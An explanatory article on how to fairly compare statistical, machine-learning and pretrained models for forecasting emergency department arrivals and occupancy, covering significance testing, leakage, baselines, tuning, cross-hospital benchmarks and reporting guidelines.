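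Even when demand doesn't change permanently, some months are much harder to forecast than others. At the Hillcrest ED in San Diego, the RMSE of a simple moving average was about twice as high in the worst of four months as in the best, according to *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models*.

The forecast horizon can also change which method wins. *A Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Forecasting Models* (Etu, Monplaisir and colleagues, 2022) tested forecasts for a Detroit ED on the last 10% of its data, about 73 days in late 2020. Among the models that used only past arrivals, Holt–Winters had the lowest MAE one and seven days ahead, SARIMA at 14 days, and an LSTM at 21 and 30 days. At 30 days, Holt–Winters missed by 84 patients a day and the LSTM by 25. Holt–Winters extends recent trends, which probably worked poorly over a whole month of the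 pandemic. If the study had reported only seven-day forecasts, Holt–Winters would have looked like the best of these models.

### Could the difference be due to chance?

The Diebold–Mariano test, which several of these teams used, checks whether two methods' errors on the same days differ by more than chance would explain. The invented week used earlier to calculate the MAE shows how it works. The baseline missed by 10, 8, 5, 6, 12, 14 and 1 patients, and the model by 5, 6, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 0. Let d be the baseline's miss minus the model's miss on each day:

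d = 5, 2, 3, 2, 4, 4, 1

The average of d is 3.0 and its variance is 1.71. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

DM = 3.0 / √(1.71 / 7) = 6.1

With a long test period, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if the methods were equally accurate. Seven days are too few to rely on this rule. The full version of the test also adjusts the standard error, because forecast errors on nearby days tend to be similar.

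Comparing the two methods day by day makes the test much more sensitive. Both forecasts were poor on Saturday and good on Sunday, so each method's errors vary a lot, but the difference between them is fairly steady. If the two sets of errors had come from unrelated days, the same calculation would give only 1.5. For the same reason, two methods can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap.

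The more times a team runs the test, the more likely it is to find a significant difference by chance. The six methods in Madinah make 15 pairs. If all six were equally accurate and the 15 tests were independent, the chance that at least one pair differed at the 5% level would be 54%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 here. The regression's win over LightGBM had a p-value of 0.028, so it would no longer count as significant. Alenezi and colleagues don't mention a correction. The learning methods' wins over exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast would still be significant after one.

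Guo, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand*, used the test on a much larger scale. They forecast weekly ED admissions in Singapore for 16 groups of diseases, from one to 12 weeks ahead. They compared each of 16 models with four simple combinations of the models' forecasts, such as the average. Across all disease groups and horizons, this makes 12,288 tests. If the methods were all equally accurate, about 600 of the tests would be significant by chance. The combinations were significantly more accurate in 53% to 86% of the comparisons, depending on the disease group and horizon, so chance can't explain the overall result.

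That doesn't mean the combinations would beat the best single model. The 16 models included some weak ones, such as one that repeats the current week's count. One of the four combinations may also have had an unfair advantage, because it weighted the models by what Guo and colleagues call their "contemporaneous" errors. If these include errors for the week being forecast, the weights depend on the count the combination is meant to predict.

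The Diebold–Mariano test also treats each set of forecasts as fixed, although retraining the same model can produce different forecasts. In Madinah, LightGBM had an MAE of 3.94 in the main test. When the team retrained it with five penalties for forecasts that were too low, including the original penalty, its MAE ranged from 4.00 to 4.16. Retraining with the original penalty therefore raised the MAE by at least 0.06 patients, about a third of the gap between LightGBM and the regression.

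### Leakage

Leakage is common well beyond hospital forecasting. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also reanalysed studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to predict outbreaks much better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were hardly any better.

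Leakage can make all methods look more accurate, and it can also change their ranking, because a flexible model can often use leaked information that a simple one can't. For example, when days are split randomly between training and test sets, a random forest with the date as an input can learn the level of demand in each week of the year, including the weeks that contain test days, whereas a regression with only a weekday effect and a straight-line trend can't.

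#### Choosing inputs with the test data

Suppose a team has a year of daily counts and 158 possible inputs, none of which has any real effect on arrivals. About eight will still be significantly correlated with arrivals at the 5% level. If the team picks those eight using the whole year and then tests on the last three months, they will seem to improve the forecasts, because the correlations came partly from those three months. If it picks inputs using only the first nine months, they will not improve the forecasts in the test. Porto and Fogliatto appear to have used all their data to choose inputs at the 11 EDs.

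Tuominen and colleagues had 158 possible inputs in their study of daily arrivals, including 65 local events. Their two selection methods kept 30 and 29 of these events. The team suspect that some were selected only because there were so many to choose from, since several seem too small to affect an ED.

#### Using weather that nobody knew yet

Both Tampere studies, the Haifa study and the study at the 11 EDs used the weather measured on the day being forecast, when a hospital would have only a weather forecast. This leak probably matters little for predicting tomorrow's arrivals, because next-day weather forecasts are good. In the journal version of the occupancy study, LightGBM's error was only 0.03 patients lower with all 167 inputs, including the measured weather, than with none of them, so the leak can hardly explain why LightGBM beat ARIMA.

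The problem gets worse at longer horizons, since nobody can forecast rain on a particular day a month ahead. Etu and colleagues used historical weather records in models that forecast up to 30 days ahead. If these were the records for the day being forecast, a hospital could not reproduce the longer forecasts in practice.

Two easy solutions are to use the weather forecasts published the day before, as the Mallorca team did, or the previous day's weather, as Vollmer and colleagues did.

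### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

A learning method can also win because the competing methods were given too little information or set up with too little care. At the Tampa ED, XGBoost's error was 9% lower than ARIMA's, with a p-value below 0.001. If Huang and colleagues had tested no other statistical method, they would have found a clear advantage for machine learning. But they also tested SARIMA, which adds a seasonal pattern to ARIMA, and it was about as accurate as XGBoost, even without the information about public holidays that XGBoost had.

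The baseline may also have less data to learn from. In the Tampere occupancy study, the statistical methods appear to have used only the last 168 hours (one week) at a time, while the machine-learning methods in the journal version trained on 12,840 hours. A model fitted to one week of data can't learn how Mondays usually differ from other days, because it has only one Monday. Part of LightGBM's 15% advantage over ARIMA may therefore come from training on more data.

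In Madinah, exponential smoothing used a daily cycle but no weekly one, and had none of the 183 inputs the other models used. Its MAE was 4.21, compared with 3.75 for ridge regression. But when Alenezi and colleagues removed past arrival counts from the regression's inputs, its MAE rose to 4.71. Whether the regression beat exponential smoothing therefore depended on whether it had those counts. The regression also received the counts for the three hours before each forecast, and the team don't specify whether exponential smoothing did too.

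Settings are another source of unfairness. Most learning methods have settings, known as hyperparameters, that a team must choose before training, such as the number of trees. Teams usually try many combinations on a separate part of the data, which is called tuning. Vollmer and colleagues tested several ways of doing it. These are the errors at Charing Cross one day ahead, as MAE:

| Data used to choose the settings | Penalised linear regression | Boosted trees |
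|---|---|---|
| The previous day | 10.72 | 12.50 |
| The whole validation period | 10.51 | 10.68 |

The regression's error was 14% lower than the boosted trees' with poor tuning, but less than 2% lower with better tuning. A researcher who proposes a new method has more reason to tune it well than to tune its competitors. Alenezi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by tuning each of their four feature-based models with the same budget of 100 trials.

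### Do learning methods beat statistical ones?

The evidence is mixed. In this table, the relative error is the learning method's error divided by that of the best statistical or linear method in the same test. Errors are MAEs in patients, except in the third row, where they are MAPEs.

| Forecast | Test | Best statistical or linear method | Best learning method | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
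| Daily arrivals, St Mary's, London | 730 days | Linear regression, 14.27 | Boosted trees, 14.33 | 1.00 |
| Daily arrivals, Charing Cross, London | 730 days | Exponential smoothing, 10.46 | Boosted trees, 10.63 | 1.02 |
| Daily arrivals, Tampere | 534 days | ARIMAX, 6.6% | Random forest, 7.4% | 1.12 |
| Daily arrivals, Tampa | 453 weeks | SARIMA, 9.60 | XGBoost, 9.61 | 1.00 |
| Hourly arrivals, Madinah | 14 days | Ridge regression, 3.75 | Convolutional network, 3.80 | 1.01 |
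| Hourly occupancy, Tampere | 365 days | ARIMA, 7.78 | LightGBM, 6.63 | 0.85 |

The machine-learning methods clearly won only in the last row. Hourly occupancy may suit them better, since it provides far more data than daily arrivals and depends on how long patients stay as well as how many come. But this is also the study where the statistical methods had the least data. Testing a linear model with the same history and inputs as LightGBM would help separate the two explanations. The researchers didn't do this, but their data and code are public, so others still could.

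#### Two London hospitals

*A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* uses eight years of daily arrivals at St Mary's, which averaged 208 a day, and Charing Cross, which averaged 106. Vollmer and colleagues forecast arrivals for every day of the final two years. The linear and machine-learning methods had the same inputs, including recent arrivals, holidays, Google searches for "flu" and the Notting Hill Carnival. At both hospitals, linear regression and boosted trees differed by less than 0.1 patients a day, too little to matter.

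At Charing Cross, exponential smoothing had the lowest error one day ahead, but its MAE rose to 17.60 three days ahead, compared with about 10.7 for linear regression. Its MAE was lower seven days ahead, at 14.55, which is strange because forecasts normally get harder as the horizon grows. Exponential smoothing and the other time-series methods used only past arrivals and may have missed the weekly pattern, which matters less seven days ahead because that is the same weekday. Depending on the horizon, exponential smoothing could be called the best method in this study or one of the worst.

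The team also combined the methods into one forecast. The combined forecasts had MAEs of 14.51 and 10.60, slightly worse than the best single method at each hospital, although the team describes them as more accurate than any single method.

#### One method near both ends of the ranking

For daily arrivals in Tampere, the most accurate method was ARIMAX with the few calendar and weather inputs used in Whitt and Zhang's Haifa study. With all 158 inputs, ARIMAX had a MAPE of 8.4%, no better than repeating yesterday's count. The random forest's accuracy fell between those of the two ARIMAX models, so whether ARIMAX beat it depended on which inputs ARIMAX used. Two methods that keep updating their weights had a MAPE of 6.9%, which was not significantly worse than the best ARIMAX.

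The copied method's MAPE was 8.4% in Haifa and 6.6% in Tampere. Tuominen and colleagues conclude that MAPEs from different hospitals aren't directly comparable. The sizes of the two EDs could explain the whole gap. Haifa had 135 arrivals a day and Tampere about 260, so Poisson noise alone would produce MAPEs of 6.9% and 4.9%.

#### Which measure?

The best method also depends on what the hospital wants from the forecast. Alenezi and colleagues sorted the test hours into quiet, medium and busy ones, and checked how often each forecast fell into the right group. The convolutional network was right 62% of the time and LightGBM 49%. The seasonal naive forecast, which had the highest MAE of all six methods, beat LightGBM with 54%. LightGBM identified only 4% of the busy hours because most of its forecasts were in the medium group.

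In the preprint of the Tampere occupancy study, N-BEATS had the lowest MAE, but a network called DeepAR was best at predicting whether the next day would be crowded, with an AUROC of 0.76. DeepAR and ARIMA had about the same MAE, but ARIMA's AUROC was only 0.60.

### Pretrained models

Since 2025, researchers have also tested pretrained models. Yen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared one with several other methods for forecasting daily ED visits over seven days at six hospitals in Taiwan (*Pre-trained large language models outperform statistics and machine learning forecasting visits*). They trained the other methods on data from 2007 to 2017 and tested all the methods on data from 2018 to 2022.

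Over the whole test, the pretrained model had the lowest MAPE, at 7.59%, followed by LightGBM at 8.08%. The gap was wider during the pandemic, when the pretrained model had a MAPE of 9.03% and LightGBM 10.60%. But before the pandemic, a smaller neural network called TiDE was the best method, with a MAPE of 5.89%, so it would have ranked first if the test had ended in 2019.

The pandemic may also have made the comparison less fair. The other methods were trained on data that ended in 2017, so they had no examples of how a pandemic affects visits. A pretrained model makes each forecast from the recent counts it receives, so its forecasts can adjust to a new level of demand straight away. If the team didn't retrain the other methods during the five-year test, some of the pretrained model's advantage may come from its access to newer data. Retraining the other methods every month, as in Tampere,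 would have made the test harder for the pretrained model.

#### A live comparison in San Diego

In *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models*, Poursoltan and colleagues (2025) compared methods in real time. Every morning from July to October 2024, they forecast the number of boarding patients at two EDs for the next four days. One model was TimesFM, a pretrained time-series model from Google. Another was vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical method that forecasts several series together from their past values, in this case boarding, surgery and the number of patients in the hospital. The team refitted the trainable models daily.

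These are the RMSEs in patients, with the lowest in each column in bold:

| Method | La Jolla, 1 day | La Jolla, 4 days | Hillcrest, 1 day | Hillcrest, 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last two weeks | 14.85 | 14.85 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| VAR | 8.76 | 12.62 | 5.09 | 5.91 |
| XGBoost | 10.18 | **12.50** | 5.28 | 7.31 |
| VAR and XGBoost combined | **8.55** | 12.52 | 5.08 | **5.90** |
| TimesFM | 14.54 | 16.88 | 5.71 | 6.00 |
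| TimesFM with other inputs | 8.66 | 13.37 | **5.05** | 6.38 |

In forecasts made four days ahead, XGBoost was the best method at La Jolla and the worst at Hillcrest. Many of the other differences between methods are too small to mean much over four months. VAR was close to the best in all four columns, and the health system chose it for daily use, partly because it is easier to interpret.

TimesFM performed poorly at La Jolla when it had only past boarding counts, with a one-day error of 14.54. With the other inputs, its error fell to 8.66, slightly below VAR's. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that boarding at La Jolla depends heavily on surgery and on referrals from clinics, which follow the working week. This weekly cycle also makes the two-week average a weak baseline there, because the average ignores the difference between weekdays and weekends. The seasonal naive forecast would have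 been a better test of whether the new methods had learned anything beyond the weekly pattern.

The paper lists VAR's two-day error at Hillcrest as 5.04, which is probably a misprint for 5.74. The listed figure is lower than the one-day error and far below the combined method's 5.74, but according to the abstract, the combined method was 0–3% better than VAR.

#### Has the model already seen the answers?

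Pretrained models create a new kind of leakage, because their training data may include the series later used as a test. The daily counts for the 11 EDs have been public since 2019, and Tuominen and colleagues published theirs for Tampere, covering 2015 to 2019, in 2022. A newer model could have been trained on either series, which would make even a time-ordered test unfair. None of these studies shows that this has happened, but a good result on old public data is weaker evidence for a pretrained model than for one that a hospital trained itself.

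A model can also learn about the test period indirectly. The visit counts in Taiwan came from the hospitals' own medical records, so they probably weren't in the pretrained model's training data. But a language model trained on text from after 2022 might have learned when Taiwan's COVID-19 outbreaks happened. If the prompts included dates, the model could in principle use that information, which no forecaster had at the time.

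The San Diego comparison largely avoids this problem because the team made the forecasts before the patients arrived. But because the test was live, hospital leaders received VAR's forecasts every morning and could have responded to a forecast of crowding by discharging patients earlier or postponing surgery. If that had prevented the crowding, a good forecast would have counted as an error. Poursoltan and colleagues think the effect was small, since about as many counts as expected fell within VAR's predicted ranges, and the hospitals were still working out how to act on the forecasts.

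## What would a fair comparison across hospitals look like?

Hospitals could make their forecasts comparable by agreeing on a few rules before anyone fits a model. The order matters because each rule depends on the ones before it. For example, testing forecasts on the same dates achieves little if the hospitals count different patients.

### One count, the same hospitals and the same days

The hospitals should start by writing a shared definition of what they will count. For daily arrivals, this could be every patient of any age whom staff register at the main ED from one midnight to the next, including people who leave before treatment but not people with an appointment. The definition should also cover how to mark days when the computer system failed. This would keep research teams from choosing different exclusions, but a hospital that registers patients at the door and one that registers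 them after triage would still put some patients in different hours.

Next, the organisers should choose the hospitals and publish the finished counts, the forecast horizon and the dates for training, tuning and testing. Every method is then tested on data with the same patients, noise and unusual weeks.

The dates matter even for very simple methods. Whitt and Zhang tested three of their models for the Haifa ED over two periods, both ending in October 2007. These are the mean squared errors:

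| Method | Test from August 2006 | Test from January 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average for each weekday | 264.6 | 300.3 |
| Average of the same weekday over the last 13 weeks | 269.9 | 262.9 |
| SARIMAX | 191.8 | 186.5 |

The fixed average was slightly better than the 13-week average in the longer test and clearly worse in the shorter one. The training data for the shorter test included the 2006 war, when arrivals fell, which may have lowered the fixed average. SARIMAX performed best in both tests, so its advantage is more convincing.

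Published test data can leak into pretrained models, and if enough teams try enough methods on the same test days, one method will do well by luck. Live rounds, like the test in San Diego, prevent the leakage, and a method that won by luck is unlikely to win the next round too.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub has worked this way since April 2020, collecting forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from more than 90 research groups. Even a live round needs checks on late submissions. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) included 3,555 submissions, 230 of which arrived or changed more than 24 hours after the deadline. In each case, the forecasting team stated that it was correcting a coding mistake and had used no newer data.

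### Inputs, baselines and tuning

The organisers should then sort the methods by the information they use. Three tiers would cover most studies:

- past counts only
- past counts and the calendar, including public and school holidays
- past counts, the calendar and local data, such as weather forecasts, ambulance notifications and free beds

Teams should enter a method in every tier it can handle and compare it only with other methods in that tier. Extra inputs can improve a single model's forecasts. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, ran a pretrained time-series model on 30 general forecasting tasks, with and without inputs whose future values are known, such as planned promotions in a shop. The inputs raised its skill by 6.3 percentage points. Skill is the percentage by which a method's error is lower than a baseline's, so a skill of 25% is the same as a relative error of 0.75.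 *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) treats the choice between skill and relative error as a matter of preference.

Tiers don't make local data equally good everywhere, so results in the local-data tier will remain harder to compare.

Every tier needs the same baselines. A reasonable set is the seasonal naive forecast, the average of the same weekday over several weeks, and a statistical model with a weekly pattern, such as SARIMA. Requiring these baselines prevents a team from testing its method only against weak competitors. Even expert teams can fail to beat a simple baseline: when Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths with a baseline that repeated the latest week's count, nine did no better than the baseline. The same baseline can still be easier to beat at one hospital than at another.

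Each method should also get the same number of tuning trials, such as the 100 that Alenezi and colleagues allowed in Madinah. This removes much of the advantage that researchers can give their own method. It isn't perfectly fair, because 100 trials explore a method with two settings far more thoroughly than one with ten, and the developers of a pretrained model may have tuned it heavily beforehand. Letting teams enter their own methods, as the Forecast Hub did, at least means that each method has someone who wants it to do well.

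### Two hospitals where MAPE and relative error disagree

In this invented example, one team publishes results for a regression at North, a large city ED, and another for boosted trees at South, a small coastal ED where demand follows the tourist season. For simplicity, the MAPE here is the MAE divided by the average count.

| | North, regression | South, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Average arrivals a day | 400 | 64 |
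| MAE of the model | 17.0 | 7.1 |
| MAE of the seasonal naive forecast | 22.6 | 10.6 |
| MAPE | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| Relative MAE | 0.75 | 0.67 |

North has the better forecast by MAPE, and South has the better one by relative error. Neither figure shows which method is better. To find out, the teams have to run both methods at both hospitals:

| MAE | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 17.0 | 6.8 |
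| Boosted trees | 18.0 | 7.1 |

The regression is more accurate than the boosted trees by 6% at North and 4% at South. The boosted trees had the lower relative error in the original papers only because the naive forecast is easier to beat at South, where last week's count predicts poorly when the tourist season starts or ends.

The better method had the lower MAPE, but that was also luck. If the teams had swapped hospitals, the boosted trees would have had a MAPE of 4.5% at North, and the regression would have had a higher one, 10.6%, at South.

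### How low can a relative error go?

Even a perfect forecast has a relative error well above zero. Suppose that the expected count for each weekday, λ, stays the same from week to week, and that the actual counts are Poisson and independent. A forecaster who knows λ has a mean squared error of λ. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last week's count, which contains its own random variation, so its error is the difference between two independent counts. The variance of that difference is λ + λ = 2λ. The best possible relative error is therefore

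Relative RMSE = √λ / √(2λ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The hospital's size cancels out, and the limit for the MAE is almost the same. At such a hospital, a relative error of 0.75 is excellent, because the model has removed 25% of the naive forecast's error and could have removed at most 29%.

The limit is lower if demand changes from week to week in a predictable way. If the expected count typically differs from the previous week's by δ (as a root mean square), the naive forecast's squared error grows by δ², while the perfect forecaster's doesn't change:

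Relative RMSE = 1 / √(2 + δ²/λ)

| Typical change since last week | 64 arrivals a day | 400 arrivals a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Relative error doesn't fully remove the effect of size either. A 10% change is small compared with the noise at a small ED, but it makes the naive forecast much less accurate at a large one. At South, the typical change would be about 7 patients, which puts the limit at 0.60, so the regression's 0.64 there is roughly as close to the limit as its 0.75 is at North.

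These limits assume the forecaster knows about the change in advance, as with a public holiday. If an unexpected outbreak raises demand, every method will miss it at first, and the lowest achievable relative error will be higher.

#### A harder baseline

Averaging the same weekday over n weeks reduces the noise in the baseline. If σ² is the variance of the counts around a stable weekly pattern, the baseline's mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n), so a forecast that predicts the pattern perfectly has a relative RMSE of 1/√(1 + 1/n). Whitt and Zhang tried different values of n on their training data, so their results can be used to check this formula. The expected errors below are calculated with σ² set to half the mean squared error for n = 1.

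| Weeks averaged | Relative RMSE of a perfect forecast | Expected squared error in Haifa | Actual squared error in Haifa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seasonal naive) | 0.71 | 430.4 | 430.4 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 322.8 | 304.6 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 269.0 | 264.4 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 231.8 | 248.3 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 222.9 | 260.2 |

The theory works well for short averages. Long averages did worse than expected, probably because arrivals were slowly rising and old weeks were out of date. The 13-week average was the best, with an RMSE 0.76 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. Anyone could calculate this average in a spreadsheet, yet many papers would present a relative error of 0.76 as a success for machine learning.

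SARIMAX had a squared error of 181.6 on the same training data, which gives a relative RMSE of 0.65. It could go below 0.71 because it used holidays and temperatures and adjusted to recent demand, though errors on training data slightly understate the error on new data. A benchmark should therefore report errors relative to both the seasonal naive forecast and an average over several weeks.

### Results for each hospital before any average

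The organisers should publish every method's error at every hospital before they calculate an average, because an average MAE depends mostly on the largest hospitals. Cramer and colleagues left the national total out of their averages for the same reason. They also left out territories such as Guam, where forecasts of zero or very few deaths were usually right and would have made the models that covered them look more accurate.

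Ratios of one method's error to another's avoid the problem of scale, but they need to be averaged with a geometric mean. If method A has half of B's error at one hospital and twice B's error at another, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so A appears 25% worse. Dividing B's errors by A's also gives an average of 1.25, so B appears 25% worse too. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

The uncertainty of the average has to reflect the number of hospitals as well as the number of days. Imagine that eight hospitals each test methods A and B for a year, and that A's MAE divided by B's is 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 1.02, 0.88, 0.99, 1.05 and 0.93. The calculation uses logarithms:

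1. The average of the eight logarithms is −0.041, which gives a geometric mean of 0.96.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.060, so the standard error of the average is 0.060/√8 = 0.021.
3. With eight hospitals, the 95% interval is 2.36 standard errors either way, or 0.91 to 1.01.

A was 4% better on average, but the data are also consistent with no difference. Treating the 2,920 hospital days as independent could produce a much narrower interval, but it would be valid only for these eight hospitals. The ratio for a ninth hospital is even more uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.82 to 1.12, because that hospital could differ from the average as much as the first eight did.

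Forecast errors at different hospitals aren't independent either, since a flu wave can make the forecasts less accurate at all of them in the same week. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that ordinary tests find too many significant differences when errors are related like this. One solution is to resample the data many times, drawing hospitals at random and then whole weeks at random for all of them together, and measure how much the average ratio varies.

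### When methods cover different hospitals

In practice, some hospitals will join late and others will let only one team in, so methods will have results from different places. The Forecast Hub had the same problem. The models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation made between 9,660 and 15,460 forecasts each, for different states and weeks. The evaluation adjusted for this with a pairwise method, which Bracher (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*, sets out in full:

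1. For each pair of models, keep only the forecasts that both of them made.
2. Divide one model's average error on those forecasts by the other's.
3. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios with all the models, counting its ratio with itself as 1.
4. Divide the result by the baseline's geometric mean, so that the baseline scores exactly 1.

This invented example has two models and a baseline at four hospitals:

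| MAE | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 6 | 10 | 17 | – | 11.0 |
| Model Y | – | 9 | 15 | 24 | 16.0 |
| Baseline | 8 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 18.0 |

X has a much lower average than Y, but only because it skipped the largest hospital and Y skipped the smallest. On shared hospitals, the ratios are:

- X / baseline = (6 + 10 + 17) / (8 + 12 + 20) = 0.825
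- Y / baseline = (9 + 15 + 24) / (12 + 20 + 32) = 0.750
- X / Y = (10 + 17) / (9 + 15) = 1.125

The geometric means follow from these ratios and their inverses:

- X: (1 × 0.825 × 1.125)^(1/3) = 0.975
- Y: (1 × 0.750 × 0.889)^(1/3) = 0.874
- Baseline: (1 × 1.212 × 1.333)^(1/3) = 1.174

Dividing by 1.174 gives scores of 0.83 for X, 0.74 for Y and 1 for the baseline, so Y is the better model.

Comparing each model only with the baseline would have given nearly the same result here. But the baseline may be unusually easy to beat at a hospital that only one model covered. The pairwise method reduces this problem by also comparing X and Y directly at the hospitals that both covered.

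The Forecast Hub applied these steps to the MAE and to a score for whole ranges of possible outcomes. Bracher's slides give results for 12 models over 15 weeks in 2020. Before scaling, the Hub's combined forecast scored 0.56 and the baseline scored 1.09. Dividing the first by the second gives a scaled score of 0.51, the same ratio as comparing the two directly. The overall scores matched the direct comparisons less closely for some other pairs. The Johns Hopkins model's error was 1.38 times the Los Alamos model's on the forecasts they shared, but the ratio of their overall scores was 1.64.

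Bracher tested whether the difference between two models' scores could be due to chance by randomly swapping the scores, keeping all the forecasts from one date together. The second- and third-best models scored 0.63 and 0.72, but with only 15 dates, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.27).

The method assumes that the gaps are unrelated to how accurate a model would have been. A company that withdraws its model from hospitals where the model does badly would break this assumption, and no formula could correct for the missing results. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* recommends comparing only models that made at least half of the forecasts, which ensures some overlap but doesn't stop a team from dropping its worst hospitals.

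### Benchmarks that already exist

#### Intensive care

Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), from 2023, is software for comparing patient-level models in intensive care. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes YAIB as having two parts. The first translates several hospital databases into the same set of clinical variables, selects the patients and defines the outcomes. The second prepares the inputs, trains the models and evaluates them. A new team can therefore change the model and keep everything else the same.

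YAIB covers five prediction tasks and four databases: MIMIC, eICU, and one each from Amsterdam and Bern. Its developers found that the choice of database, patients and data preparation often affected the results more than the type of model. According to *Towards Foundation Models* (2024), most earlier work on intensive care time series considered only one centre.

Later projects have added more hospitals. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) mentions a collection with 600,000 visits, six tasks and seven datasets. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses nine datasets from the United States, Europe and China. However, two of the nine are versions of MIMIC, one covers only children, and another covers only patients with a suspected infection.

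Putting data into a shared format still requires judgement. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) extends YAIB's 48 variables to three more datasets. The researchers matched the variables by hand, chose the most commonly measured candidate when there were several, and treated a variable as missing if they found no good match. Another team could make different choices and get different results, so the mapping has to be public along with the code.

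#### General forecasting

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) is a general forecasting benchmark with 23 datasets and about 144,000 series from fields such as energy, sales and transport. It has many features of a good protocol. Every model forecasts the last 10% of each dataset in successive windows that don't overlap, and teams tune their models on the last window of the training data. Aksu and colleagues also provide a large pretraining dataset that excludes the test data, so developers can avoid leakage.

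Researchers still use GIFT-Eval to rank new models. Meyer and colleagues reported in September 2026 that one of their models ranked third among pretrained models. But a high rank is weak evidence that a model forecasts ED arrivals well. Only 1,036 of the benchmark's series, or 0.7%, are about healthcare, and these are monthly patient counts, COVID-19 deaths and births rather than ED arrivals. The benchmark also makes little use of outside inputs, according to Meyer and colleagues, so it can't show how well a model would use holidays or ambulance data.

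#### An ED benchmark

Demand forecasting has no established equivalent of YAIB, but some of the data needed to build one are already public. Van der Linden and colleagues provide daily counts for 11 EDs from 2014 to 2016, and Tuominen and colleagues provide them for Tampere from 2015 to 2019. *Forecasting hourly emergency department arrival using time series analysis* provides hourly data from an Iowa hospital from January 2014 to August 2017, which can be added up into daily counts. All 13 EDs have data for 2016, so 2016 could be a common test year, although Tampere would have little earlier data for training.

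Such a benchmark would be good enough to compare methods that a hospital trains itself. Comparing pretrained models would require newer counts or a live round. The benchmark would also be weighted heavily towards Perth, which has seven of the 13 EDs.

### A second team with the same data

Public data don't guarantee a fair comparison if each team designs its own test. The Haifa records are public, and Hu, Stockman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertain Demand Prediction in Hospitals Using Simple and Advanced Machine Learning*, used them five years after Whitt and Zhang. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

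| | Whitt and Zhang | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Daily arrivals | Hourly arrivals |
| Patients | Emergency internal medicine unit | All departments, including wards and X-ray |
| Training data | January 2004 to July 2006 | January 2004 to December 2005 |
| Test data | August 2006 to October 2007 | January to October 2007 |
| Horizon | 1 to 7 days | 3 or 7 days |

Hu and colleagues' test period matches the shorter of Whitt and Zhang's two tests, but the training data differ because Hu and colleagues dropped all of 2006 to avoid the war. Only about 60% of the arrivals they counted were at the emergency department.

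Hu and colleagues describe their errors as "much lower" than a mean squared error of 160.16 from earlier work, but the two studies' figures are for different quantities. Hu and colleagues' best result, 30.43, is for forecasts of the number of patients arriving in an hour, while the 160.16 is for forecasts of the number of patients in the unit six hours ahead. The older figure comes from Whitt and Zhang, though Hu and colleagues credit it to a paper on neural networks by Hewamalage and colleagues. Someone could just as wrongly claim that the older study was better, because its forecasts of occupancy one hour ahead had a mean squared error of 14.65.

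The figure of 160.16 was also easy to beat. Whitt and Zhang got 51.91 for occupancy by averaging its values at the same hour of the week over the previous ten weeks.

Hu and colleagues' comparison between their own methods is more useful, since all of them forecast the same hours:

| Method | Horizon | MAE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3 days | 4.17 | 0.84 |
| Linear model | 7 days | 4.27 | 0.86 |
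| LSTM | 7 days | 4.62 | 0.94 |
| Last week's count | 7 days | 4.94 | 1.00 |

The LSTM was reported to be more accurate than the linear model, but its lower error was for a shorter forecast horizon. When both models forecast seven days ahead, the linear model was clearly more accurate.

A fair comparison with Whitt and Zhang is still possible. A team could train the LSTM on the internal medicine unit's arrivals up to the end of 2006, forecast each day of 2007 one day ahead, and compare its squared error with SARIMAX's 186.5.

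### What do reporting guidelines ask for?

Following reporting guidelines would make such differences easier to notice. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Teams using it should report the source and dates of the data, the rules for including patients, the definition of the outcome and how they handled missing values. They should also describe how the patients, outcomes and inputs differ between the training and test data. The results should include accuracy with confidence intervals and any differences between hospitals that the team examined. Teams should also state whether others can get the data and code.

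PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps reviewers judge studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how the team tested it, covering the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers use the answers to rate the quality of the development and the risk that the reported accuracy is biased. They also rate applicability, meaning how well the study's patients, inputs and outcome fit the reviewers' own question.

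Both are for models that predict outcomes for individual patients, though most of their items would also suit demand forecasts. EPIFORGE 2020, a guideline for research on epidemic forecasts, is a closer match, and Cramer and colleagues followed it.

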